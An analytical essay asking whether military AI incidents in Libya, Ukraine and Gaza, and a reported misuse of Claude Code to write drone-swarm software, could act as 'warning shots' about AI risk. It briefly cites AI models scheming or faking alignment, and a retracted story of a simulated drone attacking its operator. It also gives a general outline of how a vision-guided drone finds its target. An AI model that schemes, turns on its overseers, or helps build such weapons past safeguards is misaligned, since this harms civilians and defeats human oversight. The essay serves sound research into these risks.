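# Military autonomous weapon incidents as possible AI warning shots

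## What would make a military incident an AI warning shot?

An AI warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but leads many people or governments to take a larger danger from artificial intelligence seriously and act on it. People who worry about advanced AI borrowed the phrase from the military practice of firing past a target to make it stop. Some of them hope that a bad but survivable event will persuade people whom arguments have not. War is an obvious place to look for such an event because armed forces already use AI to find, rank and attack targets, people die in those attacks, and killer robots have been common film villains for decades. If harm from AI were enough on its own to cause alarm, the alarm should have started with these attacks.

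### What writers on AI risk mean by the term

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a warning shot loosely, as an AI emergency, possibly a catastrophic one, that makes the world much more aware of the risks of advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. *Warning shot* (2023), a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is stricter. It requires the event to be a global catastrophe that raises concern about worse ones to come, so no single drone strike could qualify. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that everybody sees and knows that everybody else has seen. It also notes that people often use the three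 terms interchangeably.

At the mild end, *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the same forum, includes "proto-warning shots", cases in which AI models schemed or pretended to share their developers' goals. None was a catastrophe, but according to the post, they have already shaped the debate.

All of these definitions identify a warning shot by its effect on people, so it is hard to recognise one beforehand. An event that alarms one official may look to another like a bug that engineers can quickly fix. Barnett and Scher therefore treat which events would matter to which decision makers as an open research question. Their candidates include a small-scale disaster, an AI that tries and fails to do something its developers never wanted, and an AI that is very capable in areas that matter to national security. The last need not hurt anybody, and it might not frighten military officials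 either. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that supports MIRI's call for a halt, imagines a drone with AI-written software beating ten older drones in a dogfight, and expects that many governments would see an opportunity and invest.

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much*, doubted that warning shots would change much, using the COVID pandemic as a test case. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares argued that a ban faced little opposition beyond a handful of scientists with a stake in the research, whereas AI has enormous sums of money behind it. Commenters replied that governments did act after the September 11 attacks, and that they acted on the Y2K bug and on asteroids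 without waiting for a disaster.

I think the commenters are right that one failure does not make a rule.

 

September 11 is an awkward example of a warning shot because a shock builds support for whatever plans people have ready. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States responded to the attacks partly by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do.

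A warning shot can also lead governments to deploy AI faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In the model, a warning shot raises each player's estimate of the damage a catastrophe would do. But the loser of the race gets almost nothing, so the higher estimate hardly weakens the incentive to deploy first, and a player who trusts its own system more than its rival's has a new reason to hurry. Only a change in the payoffs, for example through liability rules, slows the modelled race. The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything, which is not true of an army buying drones. Still, a government that sees a rival's weapon do something terrible may well decide that it needs a better weapon.

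Others doubt that anyone needs a warning shot. *Warning Shots*, another 2026 post, points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before seeing one detonate.

### Three conditions

A military incident counts as an AI warning shot only if all of these hold:

1. AI contributed causally to the harm.
2. People came to know this and believe it.
3. They changed policy or their own behaviour because of it.

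An incident meets the causal test if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had people done the same job without the AI. The AI does not have to be the only cause or to have made the final decision. For example, software that lets a headquarters attack many more targets in a day can contribute to deaths even if an officer approved every strike.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* drops this requirement and asks only that people perceive AI as the cause. That seems right as a prediction about politics, but a scare over an incident that never happened is poor evidence of how people respond to real harm. In June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator, who kept vetoing its strikes. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test*, describes what followed. News outlets around the world repeated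 the story, and many people believed it. A retraction came a day later. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story called it a thought experiment. Campaigners kept citing the story as a reason for new law.

To believe that AI helped cause an incident, people must learn that it was involved and accept that it was partly to blame. Armed forces classify much of what they do with AI, so outsiders may never learn that software played a part. Those who do may still blame the commander, the enemy or bad luck. It also matters who believes AI was a cause, since an accident can alarm a defence ministry without the public ever hearing about it.

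The condition about policy is met only if policy changes because of the harm. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the stated purpose was to keep pace with fast-moving AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could put soldiers and allies at risk, and asked about any revision that would shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. An update made to keep pace with AI would change policy on military AI without responding to any harm, and it might loosen the rules.

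Barnett and Scher want emergencies to produce robust solutions rather than "shallow, local patches". An army that grounds a drone for a week while engineers correct its software has changed its behaviour, but it has not taken a larger danger seriously. An incident could also alarm a country without leading it to act. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a 2023 forum post, describes a point at which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures "possible, though not inevitable".

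The effect of an incident also depends on which larger danger people come to fear. A massacre by drones might serve as a warning shot only about weapons, leading governments to restrict drones and leave the companies that build advanced AI alone. Most of the writers above hope for a broader warning, but *Will there be warning shots?* is pessimistic about getting one. It argues that any AI weak enough to cause a survivable disaster is also weak enough for people to say that the disaster reveals nothing about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

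### Kinds of military AI

News reports use "AI weapon" to describe very different things. Targeting support systems are at one end of the range. They propose, rank or check targets, while a person formally approves each attack. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses AI to pick out what might matter, but does not fire weapons itself. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* reports that about 80,000 US personnel use Maven, and that image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster and language models then made it another five times faster.

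With terminal guidance, the software runs on the weapon itself. For example, a pilot flying a small attack drone by video link might pick out a truck and lock on to it, then lose the link to jamming when the drone is a few hundred metres away. The onboard software keeps tracking the truck and steers the drone into it. It completes the attack without the pilot, but on a target the pilot chose.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli-made Harpy, a loitering munition, which is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on their source without a person choosing the particular radar. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who chooses the target, so not all of them are autonomous. Some weapons have both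 autonomous and operator-controlled modes, which is partly why it is hard to say whether autonomous drones have killed people in Libya and Ukraine.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers also sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that person has chosen or approved. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

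Maven keeps a person in the loop. The drone with terminal guidance does too, because the pilot chose the truck, but after the link fails the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a school bus pulls up alongside. Once a Harpy is launched, no person is in the loop.

These labels describe a person's formal role but give little information about what that person does. An officer who spends an hour on each proposed target is in the loop, and so is one who approves a long list without reading it. A sailor with three seconds to stop an automated gun from firing is on the loop, though that may be too little time to judge whether it should fire. Even people with enough time may accept a machine's output without proper checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

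Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase often used in the UN treaty talks on autonomous weapons. It means roughly that a person must understand and direct a use of force and be able to stop it. The US directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and very little judgment may be appropriate when a ship is under missile attack. Neither standard specifies, for example, how long someone must look at a target or how much they must understand about why the software proposed it.

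Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that people use "meaningful human control" to prescribe rather than to describe. They add that nobody presses the demand as hard for anti-personnel landmines, which can be just as harmful. That comparison is a little unfair, since most countries have banned those mines. But people do use the phrase loosely. Wood notes that campaigners invoked it over the drone that supposedly killed its operator, even though the story's premise was that a human had a veto. The campaigners would presumably answer that a veto is not meaningful if the machine can attack the person who holds it.

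### The official definitions

International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quoted when it came out, used "a human operator" instead of "an operator".

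The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines these weapons so similarly that Wood gives one definition for both bodies: systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. But the Red Cross puts more weight on what happens during an attack. A person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger the strike, and the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will hit.

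The Pentagon and the Red Cross could classify the same drone attack differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Suppose a drone can hunt vehicles unaided, but army rules allow it to attack only targets an operator has picked. A crew under fire switches on the hunting mode, and the drone destroys an ambulance. The Pentagon could say that soldiers had misused a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the Red Cross's approach, the attack was autonomous because no person chose the ambulance. Officials could disagree publicly and in good faith about whether an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, which would make the incident less likely to change minds about AI.

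### What is new about these weapons

Taken literally, the definitions also cover some old machines. Wood counts the Phalanx, an automatic gun that many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, and concludes that autonomous weapons have been a mainstay of modern militaries for decades. Bareis and Bächle say that fully autonomous weapons are still largely a conceptual possibility. The two claims are compatible because Bareis and Bächle mean weapons completely beyond human control, but someone who reads only one of them will get a very different picture of how far the technology has developed.

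Mines, which are older still, explode when something presses on them hard enough. The Phalanx fires at objects whose speed and course on radar look like those of an attacking missile. Both work without a human decision about the particular target, but engineers chose their triggers and can explain them.

The newer element is software that learns to recognise targets, such as tanks or soldiers, from thousands of example images. Its makers cannot fully write out the rule it has learned. The software lets a weapon search a street or a wood, where a simple trigger would be useless and civilians may be close by, but it can also fail in ways nobody listed in advance. A mine has no such software, so one that kills a family is not an AI warning shot, however widely people hear of it. Nor is an accident with an older automatic gun, though it can show how crews and governments behave when a machine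 has fired at the wrong thing.

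## Have autonomous drones killed people in Libya and Ukraine?

Autonomous drones have very probably killed people in Ukraine, and they may have done so in Libya. The strongest evidence comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone that apparently had no way of contacting an operator killed three civilians in July 2026. A Ukrainian drone maker says his drones killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier, but the Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. UN experts described drones in Libya that could attack without an operator, but they did not establish that any had done so.

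### Libya, March 2020

In April 2019, forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the capital. The UN-backed government there survived and counterattacked in late March 2020 with weapons from Turkey. The UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting in a report dated 8 March 2021. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reprints the report's paragraphs that later made headlines.

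In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating fighters. It gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples of the autonomous systems. The panel said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

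The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that flies at a target and explodes close to it. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision, software that recognises objects in camera images. STM advertises that it can attack vehicles and people, whereas the Harpy looks only for radar signals. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the Verge, a technology news site, that this difference matters because a child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

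The panel did not write in these paragraphs that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked anyone without an operator. The word "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft may have done all of the hunting. Any Kargu-2s that did attack may have had a data link to an operator, even if they were able to attack without one.

Paragraph 64 does mention "significant casualties", and the Verge's article, which Rešlová also reprints, takes these to be casualties among Haftar's forces. That looks like a misreading, because the panel seems to have been counting lost missile launchers. The sentence immediately follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 anti-aircraft systems and goes on to describe how their crews tried to avoid jamming.

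Around the end of May 2021, almost three months after the report, several publications announced that killer robots might have hunted people by themselves for the first time. One headline was "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here". The Verge published an article that tried to calm things down, and two of the experts it consulted disagreed about what the panel had meant. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He added that the same battle involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to any one weapon.

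McDonald's reading is closer to the text, because the panel gave evidence of the drones' capabilities but almost none of how they were actually used. The Red Cross seems to have taken a similar view. In August 2021 it told governments that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, under close human supervision and away from civilians. It is unlikely to have described their use this way if it had believed that autonomous drones pursued infantry in Libya in spring 2020.

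Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument about a "first" killing was a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that the law requires the people who use a weapon to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone wounded or surrendering, but does not require a human decision at the moment of each attack. A commander could do much to protect civilians by sending the drones only where there are none. Sparing the wounded is harder, especially when the targets are soldiers in retreat. A camera may not reveal that somebody is unconscious. Software might be trained to treat a dropped rifle as surrender, but a badly injured soldier may be unable to drop it.

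### How most AI-guided drones in Ukraine work

Libya's war involved a handful of advanced drones, while both armies in Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers. Many of the drones in Ukraine now carry some AI, but few of these are autonomous weapons. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, until recently the two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance, which steers a drone in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

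The main reason for putting AI on small attack drones is jamming. A pilot steers the drone by watching live video from its camera, so the drone has to send video and receive commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and drowns out the signal. The link also fails if the drone drops below the radio horizon, where the ground blocks the signal. Both problems get worse as a drone dives towards a target many kilometres from its pilot. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the military expert Roman Svitan gives these two reasons for putting AI on drones. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, named two further goals, needing fewer operators and getting around the limits of human ability.

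*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, describes a test in which seven companies competed to sell guidance modules to the armed forces. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Six of the seven companies passed. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the software controls it only briefly.

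The published pass mark was two hits in three attempts. That is a reasonable standard for a cheap weapon that would otherwise lose its signal and crash, but it measures only whether the drone reaches the vehicle it locked on to, not whether that was the right vehicle.

The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in attacks. It gave no starting figure, so the total could be hundreds of strikes or tens of thousands. The ministry said that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike".

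Even on a cautious guess, drones with terminal guidance have killed far more people than the drones in the Libyan and Ukrainian cases reported as autonomous killings. AI was a cause of many of those deaths, because the drone would have missed without it. Yet these strikes rarely appear in lists of AI incidents, since a soldier picked the target and the target was usually another soldier or a military vehicle. The press has looked for rarer cases in which no person chose a specific target.

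### The test near Bakhmut, about 2024

*New Scientist* reported such a case on 10 June 2026. Its headline stated the killings as a fact, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's main source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup.

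Kokhanovskyy spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives the fullest retelling. About two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light*, each drone was designed to circle for about ten minutes and then enter "Terminator mode", in which it searched a set area and attacked what it found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones sent back no video and nobody could call them off. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

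If this is right, the drones were autonomous weapons by any of the usual definitions, because a person chose only the area and the software selected whom to attack within it. The pilot would have had no role in the attacks, whereas in Libya the pilot's role is unclear.

There are reasons to believe Kokhanovskyy's account. He was in a position to know, gave a number and a place, and described something that Ukrainian policy forbids. He also claimed only two soldiers and a truck, and people who invent battlefield successes usually claim more. But as a drone maker, he has an interest in saying that his drones can kill without a pilot. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, with people involved only at the last step.

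No one could watch the attack because there was no video from the ten drones. The evidence for the deaths is that the pilots saw two bodies and a wrecked truck when they flew over later. Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar were among the most heavily shelled places in the war, so something else could have killed the two people and wrecked the truck. The test itself is therefore more believable than the death toll.

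The date is a little uncertain too. Most accounts put the test in 2024, but Komersant Ukrainian places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which was over by the end of 2023. In the same article, Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. That would make it a backup for jammed drones, whereas Kokhanovskyy says the team switched the mode on deliberately. Perhaps the software can do both.

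The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and seems unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that can select and attack targets without a person. The same article reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, but this cannot be literally true, since the defence ministry boasts about AI that guides weapons in that stage. Tom's Hardware gives a more plausible version of the rule, a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. Officials at the embassy's event said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rule. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged that Ukraine is also testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has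 reported any deaths from those tests.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated its trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic whom *New Scientist* consulted concluded that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. Ten drones for three known targets is an unremarkable result, but a single trial with two-year-old software is weak evidence about what works now. The ban is also enough to explain why the company has not tried again.

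Later accounts dropped the hedges, though none had a second witness. Futurism announced the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous robot weapon. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also calls the test the first confirmed instance of AI systems killing people in combat. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) was reporting in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drones had killed "at least two combatants", although the count of "a couple of soldiers" was only an estimate made from the air.

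### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Zaporizhzhia case is better documented because the drones left wreckage and the victims were civilians in a city. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station there. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, along with Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone with no operator involved.

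The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. According to Meduza, they found that the drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian type that looks like a small model aeroplane, with cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also found that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, mainly for robots and machine vision.

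Missing antennas and radio silence are, on their own, weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need a radio, and neither does one that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes. The contents of the drone's computer are stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could read its memory. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need a list of target types.

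Outsiders have checked some of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two wrecked drones of the same kind, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module inside each. The Insider, another Russian outlet in exile, adds that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its Jetson Orin. The company denied selling the module in Russia but admitted that third-party resellers have plenty of them. Ukrainian military intelligence has also reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that date it to March 2025, after the West had restricted such exports.

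Nvidia could confirm the make of the computer but not what it was doing on 6 July. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the experts who interpreted its code are from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants tighter controls on chips. The experts may well be right, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack and says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. But the evidence that Russia flies drones of this kind is stronger than the evidence about what this particular drone did in its last few seconds.

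Ukrainian experts have reconstructed those seconds as follows. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. On the final approach its software, which had been trained to recognise propane tanks, looked for a target. Before reaching the tanks, the drone failed to get around a building (Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it hit a wall) and exploded near people who, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, were sheltering there.

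So the software did not choose these three people. Humans decided to attack the petrol station, where civilians buy fuel. If the reconstruction is right, the software then chose a tank there and flew the drone badly. One could fairly say that the station was the target and that the drone was a small cruise missile that could find the most flammable part. On that view a person selected the target, and the drone may not be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Under the Red Cross's approach it is one, because its user did not pick the specific object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reasons the same way, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

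It is also unclear whether AI made the harm worse. A skilled pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building and hit the propane tanks, and a fire at a petrol station could have killed more than three people. But Ukraine might have jammed a piloted drone before it got that far. AI contributed most clearly by making the attack possible without a radio link. Only the Ukrainian investigators have seen the details needed to tell whether a bad decision by the AI in the last few seconds also contributed.

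The experts' claims about this case are narrower than the headlines. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called it the first documented instance of a Russian drone using an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these to be the first deaths inflicted by Russia with no human in the loop. Both claims are limited to Russia, so they don't rule out earlier deaths in the Ukrainian test or in Libya. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), which also has an AI-written summary, calls it "one of the first confirmed cases".

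### How such a drone finds its target

The Ukrainian findings, together with the way that image-recognition software generally works, suggest this sequence:

1. Engineers train the software to recognise certain kinds of object, such as propane tanks, and load it onto the drone's computer.
2. Operators choose a destination, such as a particular petrol station, and load images of the ground along the route.
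3. In flight, the computer compares the view from the camera with the stored images, works out where the drone is and corrects its course. It needs neither a pilot nor satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam.
4. Near the destination, the software searches each camera frame for the kinds of object it has learned. It typically gives every candidate a score for how well it matches, and selects one that scores high enough.
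5. The computer steers to keep that object in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it.

UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* describes a Russian drone that had this equipment before the Molniyas. It carried a 14-megapixel camera, a Jetson module, terrain matching and a laser rangefinder. The rangefinder measures the distance to whatever is in front of the drone, which is hard to judge from a single camera image. Software that recognises tanks well can still fly the drone into a wall if it hasn't been trained to detect walls. Nothing in the sequence requires the software to check whether people are standing next to the tank.

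With terminal guidance, the pilot does step 4 and the software does step 5. Software that does both steps can use the same camera and computer, so an army that already has thousands of drones that can lock on to a truck needs only a software change to let them look for trucks. Smith argued in March 2026, before the Ukrainian test became public, that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons was narrower than most policymakers wanted to admit. The systems he examined could already navigate alone, keep going under jamming and finish the strike once a person had picked the target.

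Jamming also gives armies a reason to make that change. A pilot who loses the picture 500 metres from the target can lock on before that happens, but if jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, the pilot has nothing to lock on to, and the drone is wasted unless it can search for a target itself.

### Russian developers who used Claude

The software on the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a cheap computer and recognised objects, as factory robots do. It had little in common with the large general-purpose models that most people now mean by AI. Those models have been involved in a different way, by writing code.

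In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group started in mid-May 2026 and called its project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and tests programs, to build most of what such a swarm would need. The group built a shared memory that let drones coordinate even if some failed, and terminal guidance that steered by camera and sent the command to detonate. It also built a tool for locating enemy drone pilots from their radio signals. A small language model on board was to decide whether a drone should attack, keep watching or return to base.

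The developers designed the swarm to kill without a person in the loop. The onboard model could select targets and issue the command to detonate, and its list of target types included "person". The developers trained the software on combat footage from Ukraine that they had collected online and sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". They also put Russian equipment on a list of things not to attack. In demonstrations, they repeatedly used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target.

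The group tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic did not report that any of it had flown in combat. Anthropic judged that the developers were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not part of the Russian state. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and others, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team accessed Claude through rented servers that hid its location, until Anthropic banned the accounts.

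Only Anthropic can read the conversations, so nobody outside the company can check this account. Anthropic has some reason to present itself as vigilant, but it was also admitting that people had used its product for months to develop weapons despite its safeguards, which a company would not make up. In the same document, it described five other weapons cases, from China, Yemen and Russia. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

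Russian spies appear to want the same technology. In another case in the document, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout their operations. They emptied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the full development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how it was built.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI models would have been much less useful a year earlier for improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The company's own tests, which include engineering a simulated drone to hit a moving target, also show steady improvement.

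There is no sign that Claude was involved in the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The freelancers began work in mid-May, and Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones over the city that month, so the Russian military almost certainly had its software before the freelancers could have supplied any.

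## What part did AI play in the bombing of Gaza?

Software helped the Israeli military find buildings and people to bomb in Gaza much faster than its analysts could have alone. Commanders decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and early in the war they allowed far more than in the past. The faster targeting and the higher limits each made the other deadlier. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a Gaza Health Ministry count of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. If AI contributed to even one in twenty of them, it did far more harm in Gaza than autonomous drones did in Libya and Ukraine.

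### How the systems fit together

Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory*, from late 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *Lavender* (2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. All the interviewees were anonymous.

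The officers described three main systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. "Where's Daddy?" signals when a marked person has gone home.

Suppose a man in Gaza is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changes his phone and his address. Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to treat these as suspicious signs, so it gives him a high score on a scale from 1 to 100. His score is above the threshold officers have set for potential targets. An officer checks that he is male, for example by listening to his voice, and adds him to "Where's Daddy?". When that system sends an alert, the officer looks at an estimate of how many civilians are in the house, and if it is within the permitted number, the air force can bomb the house. For a junior suspect, the air force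 usually used an unguided bomb, which was cheaper and destroyed the whole building.

The estimate of the number of civilians could be badly wrong. It often came from a crude model based mainly on mobile phone use in the wider neighbourhood, according to a New York Times investigation reposted by Palestina Komitee as *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The air force also sometimes struck hours after anyone had last located the target, so a strike could kill a family after the target had left.

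Accounts differ on how Gospel and Lavender are connected. +972 describes them as separate tools, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post's sources described Gospel as an umbrella system that took in Lavender's scores along with other estimates. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, reports that another program, Fire Factory, helped plan the air strikes and was first used in combat in 2021.

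### How solid are the figures?

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the best-known figure. Four of the six officers gave roughly this number. One of them, a senior officer whom +972 calls B., said it was a peak and that the total depended on where the army set the threshold. When officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, and Lavender marked more people, including police and civil defence workers.

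The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. If the sample contained 400 names, ordinary sampling error could put the number anywhere from about 2,600 to 4,800.

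The true number was probably higher than 3,700. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a looser test than belonging to its military wing, and one source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold also tends to add more mistakes, so an error rate measured at a higher threshold may understate the rate for the longest list. An earlier +972 article reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. By that rough measure, a list of 37,000 would include at least 7,000 people from outside Hamas, even if it included every member. Some of those people would have been Islamic Jihad fighters, whom Lavender was also meant to find.

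People whom Lavender wrongly marked were not always bombed, but there was little to prevent it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind. The 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of his own work, though other sources also said that officers were only required to check the target's sex.

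One source said the army could kill up to 15 civilians along with each junior suspect, and another said up to 20. B. said the limit went up and down. It was far higher for senior commanders. B. expected more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a battalion commander, and another source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

These numbers are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to how many people a typical strike killed. Killing 15 civilians with each of 37,000 suspects would have meant 555,000 civilian deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The real toll was far lower, so the army cannot have attacked most of the people on the list this way.

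### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account. It told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

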